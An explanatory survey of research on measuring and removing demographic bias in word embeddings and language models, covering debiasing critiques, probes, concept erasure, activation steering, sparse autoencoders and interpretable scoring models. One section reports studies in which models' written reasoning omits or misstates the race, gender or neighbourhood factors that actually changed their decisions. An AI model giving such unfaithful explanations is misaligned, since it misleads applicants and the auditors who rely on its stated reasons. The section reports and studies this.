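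The association test can find only biases somebody thinks to look for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that an expert in the United States might not think to test Indian surnames for caste discrimination. It describes a method that generates such tests automatically. Crowd workers confirmed that the biases this method found largely matched human stereotypes.

### Stereotypes that survive debiasing

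In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) made the most influential criticism of hard debiasing. They accepted that it completely removes the gender direction from neutral words, but objected that this direction is only an indicator of bias. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which carry similar stereotypes.

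The small size of the gender component helps explain this. The average occupation word had an overlap of 0.08 with the gender direction. For two such words with the same gender association, the direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.006, to their similarity, so removing it leaves them almost as close as before.

Gonen and Goldberg tested hard debiasing and gender-neutral GloVe. The latter trains a new embedding that concentrates gender in the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number. Gonen and Goldberg measured each word's original gender association by its position on the gender direction in the original embedding, then checked whether they could recover it from the debiased vectors.

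In one test, researchers took the 500 words most strongly associated with women and the 500 most strongly associated with men, and had a program sort them into two clusters without labelling them by gender. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words with strong gender associations and used it to predict the associations of 4,000 others. They also counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours were words with male associations, and compared this count with the profession's original gender association.

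| Test | Original word2vec | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that matches their old association | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words the classifier predicts correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a profession's old association and its number of male neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

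Guessing would be right about half the time in the first two rows, so most of the information was still there. The association test also still found stereotypes when it used people's names, which hard debiasing had not equalized. For example, women's names were still closer to family words and men's names to career words.

These figures reflect the subjects words refer to as well as prejudice. The words with the strongest male associations included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and the most strongly female ones included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Words about sport cluster because they share a subject, and no method could prevent this without destroying their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues had themselves warned that similarities between words usually mix gender with other factors that are hard to separate.

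But a classifier can exploit the information whether or not the similarity is innocent. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé classifier trained on an employer's biased decisions. Even without data on applicants' gender, it could learn to mark down one word with female associations and then mark down similar words too. Removing the gender direction therefore has much the same weakness as deleting a protected attribute from a lender's data, because the proxies remain, and an embedding may contain thousands of them.

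### Analogies that exclude the obvious answer

The analogies that made this research famous turned out to be its weakest evidence. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard programs for solving analogies never return a word from the question. A program asked to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to x" cannot answer "doctor", so it has to choose something else, however unbiased the embedding may be. They changed the code to allow words from the question and ran some well-known examples again:

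| Question | Usual answer | Answer when any word is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to x | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to x | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to x | homemaker | computer programmer |

The last row is the example in the title of the 2016 paper. Bolukbasi and colleagues disclosed the restriction in an appendix, but few people who repeated the example knew about the restriction.

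The new answers are not good evidence that the embedding is fair, because programs without the restriction tend to return a word from the question whatever the subject. For "man is to king as woman is to x", they often return "king". On a standard set of analogies with known answers, removing the restriction reduced accuracy from 74% to 21%.

Small technical choices also affect the answers. For "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the scoring formula from the 2016 paper gives "midwife" with its original settings. Slightly lowering the maximum distance allowed between two words changes the answer to "nurse", and lowering it further gives "doctors". Expanding the vocabulary from 50,000 to 100,000 words gives "gynecologist", which was just too rare for the smaller vocabulary. That answer may reflect who the patients are rather than stereotypes about doctors.

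Researchers also choose which questions to ask and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues re-examined a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the question the wrong way round, so their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They still found answers in the list that seemed to confirm the bias they expected. They corrected the mistake in later versions, but one of the answers they then reported ranked about 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce it.

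This criticism weakens the rest of the evidence less. The 2016 paper's search for she–he pairs did not start from a chosen word such as "doctor", which left less room for picking examples. The association test and the positions of occupations along the gender direction do not depend on analogies. Nissim and colleagues themselves accept that embeddings contain human biases and that the field should take those biases seriously.

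### Whether the scores predict unfair treatment

Researchers worked on embeddings because they expected less biased embeddings to make the systems built on them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no research confirming this, so they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

The researchers trained embeddings, measured their bias with the association test, and used them in two kinds of application. One was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased system might correctly link "he" to "physician" but make more mistakes when the physician is a woman. The other was hate speech detection, where a biased system might miss more of the abuse aimed at one group. The researchers then made the embeddings more or less biased, repeated the measurements, and checked whether bias in the embeddings and bias in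 the applications rose and fell together.

Across hundreds of models, they found no reliable relationship. For coreference in English, they found a moderate correlation with word2vec embeddings but none with fastText, a method that also uses parts of words. For hate speech, the combined results showed no relationship in English and no positive correlation in Spanish. The choice of embedding method could also reverse the direction of the bias. Before any alterations, the hate speech detectors with fastText were 10 percentage points more precise for abuse aimed at men than at women, while those with word2vec were 4 points less precise.

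Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the earlier study had compared measures of different biases, since some of its association tests concerned mathematics and the arts while the coreference task concerned occupations. They repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings and took the words for the association test from the application's data.

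For coreference, the correlations rose from close to zero with the original word lists to between 0.83 and 0.91 with matched words. For hate speech, they remained weak even with matched words, ranging from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest this may be because coreference depends on links between particular words, which the association test also measures, whereas a hateful word does not necessarily make a message hateful.

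An association score can therefore be informative if the analyst knows what the application will do and chooses the words accordingly, but it cannot replace a test of the application. In the coreference experiments, a system using an embedding with an association score of zero still performed about 0.1 better, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the sentences matched stereotypes.

Later studies of language models also found that results depended on how researchers measured bias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment in which an internal measure of gender bias had closely tracked bias in an application. When the internal measure used a different dataset, the relationship disappeared.

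None of these experiments tested hard debiasing. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left it out because Gonen and Goldberg's findings led them to expect that it would improve association scores without changing how applications behave. They advise developers to measure bias directly in the application, which in practice means an outcome audit.

### From fixed vectors to language models

The gender direction helps to explain where an embedding's bias is, but not which texts it came from. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) developed a method for tracing bias to its sources. A developer who knew the sources could try changing the training text instead of correcting the vectors afterwards.

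Both approaches were designed for static embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. The vector for "nurse" has to represent both the profession and the act of feeding a baby. A language model computes a new representation of the word each time, based on the rest of the sentence. A developer therefore has no fixed table of vectors to neutralize and equalize once, and has to look for bias in what the model computes as it processes text.

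## Finding and removing bias inside language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a new list of numbers, often thousands long, called its activations. The activations for "nurse" can reflect any earlier information in the text about that person.

A bias direction in a language model is a direction in the space of its activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a bias direction by comparing the vectors of words such as "he" and "she". With a language model, researchers usually run the model on two sets of texts that differ only in a protected attribute, such as job applications with typically Black and typically white names. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other to get the direction. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (2025)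 describes a way to find a gender direction without labelled texts.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from a model's activations. A researcher might run a model on 1,000 job applications, train a probe on the activations from 800 of them to predict the applicant's sex, and test it on the other 200. If the probe does much better than guessing, the activations contain information about sex. Most probes are linear, which means they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a cutoff.

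A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the invented lender's software stores numbers for each applicant's income, postcode and group, and weights them by 2, 3 and 0 to get the score. A probe could read everyone's group from the stored numbers, but deleting the group number would change no decision. Now suppose the software stores only income and postcode. A probe could do no better than guess group A for a favoured postcode and group B otherwise, which would be right for 118 of the 200 applicants, or 59%. The probe does much worse on the second system, although both systems make the same decisions.

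*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), which used a probe to look for nationality in a model's activations, acknowledges that a probe can detect information the model does not use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much its predictions changed. They found that how well a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task. Researchers therefore also change the activations and observe whether the output changes, a method that *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls causal probing.

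In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the average difference between the model's activations for the two sets of names grew through the layers until just before the last one.

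The researchers then multiplied that difference by up to 40 and added it to the model's activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. At full strength in some middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Adding differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect. Applying the reverse change to refused applicants with Black names produced few approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5, decisions about applicants with Black names were easier to flip, and in Llama-3.1 the method did not flip decisions reliably.

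Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing a model's outputs is not enough. Their experiment shows that Gemma could act on race. But changing an applicant's name shifts the activations by about the average difference, not 40 times that amount, and approval rates were equal at the smaller shift. With this prompt, information about race was present but had no measurable effect on approval rates.

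### Erasing what a linear probe could use

Equal approval rates with one prompt do not guarantee equal rates with another, so a developer may prefer to erase the information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute.
2. Remove the part of every vector that lies along the direction the classifier uses.
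3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

They tested it on word embeddings, where Gonen and Goldberg had shown that removing one gender direction left most of the gender information in place. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network, which can combine the embedding's numbers in non-linear ways, was still right 85% of the time.

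The method suits the last layer of a text classifier because that layer is linear and cannot use information that only a non-linear method could read. But erasing an attribute across a whole dataset can leave it readable in parts of the data. For example, one activation might be higher for women than men among nurses but lower among surgeons. The two differences may cancel overall, yet a classifier trained only on nurses could still identify the women. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier on a single randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes erasure across all the data from erasure within each class.

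Later work replaced the repeated rounds with a single calculation. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor of an attribute can do better than the best constant prediction if and only if every group has the same average vector. This holds for expected loss under any convex loss function, which includes the usual ones. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor does no better on the real data than it would if each person's vector were replaced by their group's average. If those averages are equal, the predictor would give everyone the same prediction.

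The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here, x is a person's vector and μ is the average of everyone's vectors. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, the formula removes only one direction.

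If the invented lender stores only income and postcode, the average vector is (0.50, 0.60) for group A and (0.50, 0.42) for group B. The formula gives everyone the same postcode value, 0.51. An applicant with a high income then scores 2 + 1.53 = 3.53 and gets the loan, while an applicant without a high income scores 1.53 and does not. The lender approves 50 people from each group, but it can no longer use postcode to predict repayment. A language model has thousands of numbers per token, so losing one direction usually matters less.

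Equal averages do not guarantee equal decisions, as the earlier example of adding points to group B's scores showed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that rankings can still carry information about group membership after the averages are equal.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a similar method that removes only the difference between two group averages. It blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and disturbed the rest of the embedding less, although nullspace projection did better on the word-embedding association test. For language models, *LEACE* recommends erasing the attribute at every layer in turn, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing.

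### Tracing bias to a component

Erasing information from a model can show whether the model depends on it, but not which parts of the model carry it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) treats individual components as possible links between an input text and a biased output. A component might be a neuron or an attention head, which moves information between tokens.

Suppose a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" more often than "he". A researcher runs the model again with "man" in place of "nurse" and records the value of one neuron. She then returns to the original sentence and gives only that neuron its value from the second run. If y is the model's preference for "she" over "he", she can compare two quantities:

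total effect = y(changed text) − y(original text)

indirect effect = y(original text, neuron's value from changed text) − y(original text)

If a neuron's indirect effect is nearly as large as the total effect, much of the bias passes through that neuron. In the gender-bias experiments, some components worked relatively independently and captured different aspects of the bias, so disabling one could leave the others' contributions in place.

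### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared editing a model's internals with the simpler remedy of telling it not to discriminate. They added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman to real résumés, then asked models whether to interview the candidates for IT jobs. Each prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With these short prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally, as in earlier research.

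The researchers then added details that a real employer might include. In some prompts, they named the company and the job locations and quoted the company's careers page. In some, they told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. With Meta's details in the prompt, the racial gap in Mistral Small's interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, even though the prompt still contained the warnings. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models for brief reasoning before their answer removed these gaps, but gaps returned when the prompt also included the instruction to accept only top candidates.

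Every significant gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's statements about diversity, which they had suspected were the cause.

They then edited the activations of four open models, whose internal numbers anyone can change. From a separate set of artificial texts, they calculated the average activations for each group and took the difference, rescaled to allow for how much each activation normally varies, as the bias direction. They changed every activation vector v to

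v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where u is the bias direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. If one group's average position is 4 and the other's is 2, the formula moves everyone to 3. The researchers did this for race and gender at every token and every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which deleting names would not remove. Before the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

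Setting the activations along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, as hard debiasing does with neutral words, badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. The invented lender shows how this can happen. If it gave everyone a postcode value of 0 instead of 0.51, even applicants with high incomes would score only 2, and it would reject everybody.

Even the midpoint edit had side effects. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates each model accepted with the realistic prompts.

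| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks say the changes in acceptance mainly reflect the correction of bias. That seems doubtful for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising the acceptance rate of white candidates to that of Black candidates would close a 12-point gap but raise the overall rate by only 6 points. The edit probably also made this model more likely to accept any candidate.

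It is also unclear how widely such directions apply. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used invented applicants whose names suggested their race. Gemma 2B admitted 26% more white than Black applicants to university, the opposite of the pattern in the hiring study, and instructions to be fair did not help. The researchers found a set of directions that represented race and averaged the activations along them across races, which reduced the bias by 37% to 57%. But directions found with one prompt format did not reliably work with another. Karvonen and Marks had more success moving from artificial texts to real résumés, but they tested only one kind of job and two racial groups. An employer who rents a commercial model cannot make such edits unless the developer offers them.

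### Splitting activations into features

A bias direction calculated from averages combines everything that differs between two groups of texts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the activations into parts that people can name. It is a second, smaller network that converts an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every number is zero, and then reconstructs the original:

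h ≈ Wz + b

Each number in z is a feature, and the matching column of W is its direction. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which its number is high. They can then raise or lower that number, convert z back into activations and run the rest of the model.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to two Gemma-2 models processing hospital notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In each model, the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black activated strongly on words such as "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Ranking notes by this feature alone would place a random Black patient's note above a random white patient's 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one.

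Feature labels need checking in the setting where they will be used. A public database had labelled one feature as being about vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in the hospital notes it responded to mentions of heart valve replacements.

To test whether the models could use the race feature, the researchers turned it up and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The researchers had chosen the strength partly by how many yes answers it produced, so the increases show how much the feature can affect answers when turned up strongly, but not how much race normally affects them.

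Turning the feature off worked well on a simple task. The researchers asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition and counted how often the patient was Black:

| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Race feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Turning off race features worked much less well on realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk of a condition from their notes. Turning off all the identified features changed the models' preference for yes over no by at most 2.9%. It left the racial gap unchanged in three of five tests and reduced it slightly in the other two. Simply instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

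In the hiring study, by contrast, an internal edit succeeded where instructions had failed. The edit applied a direction calculated directly from group differences at every layer, whereas turning off a few named features misses any racial information stored elsewhere. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with medical concepts in realistic notes, in which case removing it would also remove clinical information. Tripathy and Buckmann similarly found no sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3 that they could identify with race, even though adding the average racial difference to the activations could reverse the model's decisions.

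In a method called SHIFT, a person looks through the features that a classifier relies on and turns off those that seem irrelevant. Its developers used it to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this test was too simple, because features tied to particular tokens were enough to pass it.

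Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model. The researchers turned each feature up and down and gave the model multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Moderate changes had little effect on the model's general ability, but stronger ones made it much less accurate. Turning up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10% and, unexpectedly, age bias by 13%. The label described the texts in which the feature was active, but it poorly predicted how the feature would affect the model's answers.

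Features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives did better and tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in the test. The multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% without lowering accuracy. But in a small comparison on political questions, Anthropic found that changing the prompt in ordinary ways was about as precise as changing features.

### What models give as their reasons

Many language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this reasoning is much easier than examining a model's activations, but in 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that it could justify a stereotyped answer without mentioning what had caused that answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports a manual review of 1,040 cases in which something in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, had biased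 the reasoning. The reasoning almost never mentioned this influence.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and some researchers hoped that the explanations from these models would reveal more about their decisions. Karvonen and Marks checked Claude 4 Sonnet, one such model, on the 63 résumés for which changing the name and pronouns reversed its decision. None of its explanations named race or gender as a factor. In one case, it gave opposite answers on the same résumé for a Black woman and a white man. It described her military and government experience as transferable and his as a possible reason to leave him out of the top group. Someone who read only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

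Ahsan and Wallace had turned up the race feature themselves, so they knew that race had caused the change, but none of the models' explanations for the higher risk mentioned race. Looking for openly prejudiced statements would not solve the problem either. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of gender bias that classified more than 27,000 chains of thought, found that explicit bias in the reasoning was only one of several behaviours that accompanied biased answers.

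The stated reasons can also be false, and they can differ between groups. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications that US lenders had refused. One version described the applicant's actual neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other described a mostly white neighbourhood with similar incomes in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both.

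Three of the models refused the first version significantly more often in most comparisons. The fourth, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons, which an audit of outcomes alone would have missed almost entirely. Among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it refused both times, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the versions with a white neighbourhood.

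A model specialised in finance often cited credit history, although the prompt contained none, and it did so more often for minority neighbourhoods in seven of 15 comparisons. A lender who copied that reason into a letter would lead the applicant to repair a record that had played no part in the decision. Models also gave the reason "Other", which does not explain the decision to the applicant and is unlikely to satisfy the US rule that reasons must be specific. Reminding the models of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act increased the number of comparisons in which "Other" was significantly more common for the minority neighbourhood from 20 to 35 out of 60.

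These results may overstate the problem in practice. The prompts gave the minority share of the neighbourhood as a number and left out credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. Agarwal and colleagues also used a different prompt format from the one the models were trained on.

### Searching for biases that models do not mention

All of these studies began with a bias that somebody already suspected. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

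1. A language model reads a few sample applications and suggests details that might affect decisions.
2. Software writes two versions of many applications, one with the detail and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test checks whether the detail changes decisions more often in one direction than in the other.
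5. Another model checks how often the reasoning cites the detail when the decision changes. If it does so in no more than 30% of the responses, the detail counts as an unmentioned bias.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Every model had at least one unmentioned bias, typically of 2 to 6 percentage points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when an applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. All the unmentioned gender biases favoured women and all the racial ones favoured minorities, which fits the hiring results above. The search also found biases that nobody had specified in advance, including one towards Spanish speakers in hiring and another towards formally written loan applications.

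In the one direct comparison, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned biases on the loan task as a similar model without reasoning training. Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned demographic details far more than the other models' responses did, and often added that these details were irrelevant. The method counts such a denial as a mention, so it could fail to flag bias when a model's response calls race irrelevant but race still affects its decision.

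To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain details, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly set aside all the open ones. But it can only find biases that the first model suggests. It also counts any unmentioned influence as a bias, including some that an employer or lender might be able to justify. Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to whoever runs the audit to judge which influences are justified.

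## Models simple enough to read

Feature attributions, counterfactuals and probes are ways to explain a model that people cannot read. An organisation that works with tabular data, where each row is a person and each column a fact about them, can often do without them by using an interpretable model and printing it in full. The printed model is itself the explanation, so the explanation has perfect fidelity.

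### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for doing this. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A post-hoc explanation that always matched the model would be the model, and nobody would need the black box.
2. An explanation that does not always match the model will sometimes mislead.
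3. On many tabular problems, an interpretable model is about as accurate as a black box.
4. Organisations should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

An explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A second model could use race to approximate those predictions fairly well, but it would be false to conclude that the first model rated a defendant high-risk because he is Black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. This criticism doesn't apply to the error rates ProPublica calculated for COMPAS, because those came from counting outcomes.

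Rudin supports the second premise with the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. One in ten recipients gets a wrong account and cannot tell that it is wrong. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. A bank that truthfully tells a rejected borrower that an income of £45,000 would have been enough is not approximating its model. Rudin replies that such statements are still insufficient for high-stakes decisions. A judge may know something that is not in the database, such as how serious the present crime was, and she needs to see what went into a score to work out how much to adjust it. This is a good argument for judges, though a rejected borrower may need less information.

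The third premise is empirical, and Rudin suggests why it might often be true. A limited set of data usually allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. She presents this as a theory rather than a proof, and finding the simple model can take a lot of computation and expertise.

She also proposes two rules for governments to consider. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

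### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the case. Rudin gives this example, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Florida data that ProPublica collected:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
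3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that makes this total as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases.

A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. One that Rudin describes, from an algorithm called RiskSLIM, predicts arrest within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, for example, and being 40 or over takes one away. The total converts to a risk:

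risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A score of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, a score of 1 means 50%, and a score of 2 means 73.1%. RiskSLIM chooses points between −10 and 10, and it too applies a penalty for each fact it uses.

An additive model replaces the fixed points with curves:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Here, b is a constant, each x is an input, and each f is a curve that the software learns from the data. A lender could print the curve for income and see that extra income helps an applicant up to £40,000 and makes no difference above that. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed, is a popular additive model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains that an EBM's prediction is the sum of the inputs' contributions, so the explanation of each decision is exact. LIME and SHAP, by contrast, estimate contributions from outside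 the model.

### The lender's rule in print

The invented lender already uses a scorecard, with 2 points for income and 3 for postcode. An applicant who saw it might think income counted for nearly as much as postcode.

But income never changes a decision, so the whole system reduces to a rule list with one rule:

Approve if the postcode is favoured. Otherwise, reject.

Both versions make the same 200 decisions, but the proxy is easier to see in the second. A regulator, a journalist or a member of the lender's own staff could read it without running any software and ask why the lender ignores income. How easily people notice a problem therefore depends partly on how the organisation writes the model down.

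Readers still need to know that postcode is correlated with group membership. Someone from another country might mistake the postcode rule for a harmless judgement about house prices. The income-only lender's rule, "approve if income is high", looks even more reasonable but produces the same gap in approvals.

A protected attribute is much easier to spot. The first rule in the CORELS list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record. Readers can see that it treats men and women differently and argue about whether it should. The list does not mention race, and a reader cannot tell from it how many more Black than white defendants have over three prior offences.

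### Simple models of reoffending

The strongest early evidence for the third premise came from comparisons with COMPAS. According to Rudin, the three-rule list has similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS on the Broward County data, although it uses only age, sex and prior offences, while COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid also reported that a simple formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS.

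The extra questions also create opportunities for mistakes. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of 130-question questionnaires will contain at least one error. Rudin cites an outside study of COMPAS that she did with Caroline Wang and Beau Coker as evidence that such errors sometimes determine bail decisions. She also cites it to argue that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot be sure, because the company keeps the formula secret. The company's documentation suggests that COMPAS would be quite readable if published, so the obstacle in this case was secrecy rather than complexity.

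The simple models do not settle the dispute over whether COMPAS was fair, because Chouldechova's equation and the doubts about arrest data apply to a model with three rules as much as to one with 137 questions.

### The cost in accuracy

Predicting arrests may be an unusually favourable case for simple models, because nobody predicts them very well. Comparisons across many tasks have more mixed results.

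In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The EBM did less well in a larger benchmark. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. The best version of the EBM scored 1292, and the leading method, a neural network, scored 1569. With that lead, the neural network should be more accurate on about 83% of datasets. Elo doesn't measure the size of each win, so the benchmark also calculates how much error a user could avoid, on average, by switching to the best method for each dataset. Switching would avoid 14.4% of the EBM's error and 6.4% of the neural network's.

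The gap has probably grown since then. The strongest new methods are tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. *TabAbax* (2026) reports that in TabArena's November 2026 results for 38 classification datasets, the best EBM had an average rank of about 65 among 99 methods and an Elo of 1149.5. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports an Elo close to 2000 for the leader on the board for all 51 datasets, though the two boards are not directly comparable.

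For lending, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random borrower who defaults a higher risk than a random borrower who repays. Guessing would score 0.5. These are the results for the traditional weighted-sum model, the best of the older black boxes and the best foundation model:

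| Model | AUC | Actual default rate minus predicted rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | +0.08 percentage points |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | −1.27 percentage points |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | +1.42 percentage points |

TabPFN-3 would rank about five more pairs of borrowers in every hundred correctly than logistic regression would, which could matter a good deal to a bank with thousands of borrowers. But logistic regression was much better at predicting how many people would default overall. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, though a lender could correct this with a further adjustment. Baesens and colleagues did not test an additive model, which can follow curves that a plain weighted sum cannot and might have closed some of the gap.

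The accuracy lost by using a simple model also varies greatly between tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) compared logistic regression and decision trees with XGBoost, a common black box, on seven datasets. On an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, XGBoost beat the better of the two simple models by 0.015 on two datasets and by 0.19 on another. It is also hard for an organisation to tell in advance which readable model to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that no method was consistently the best on classification tasks, such as deciding whether to approve a loan.

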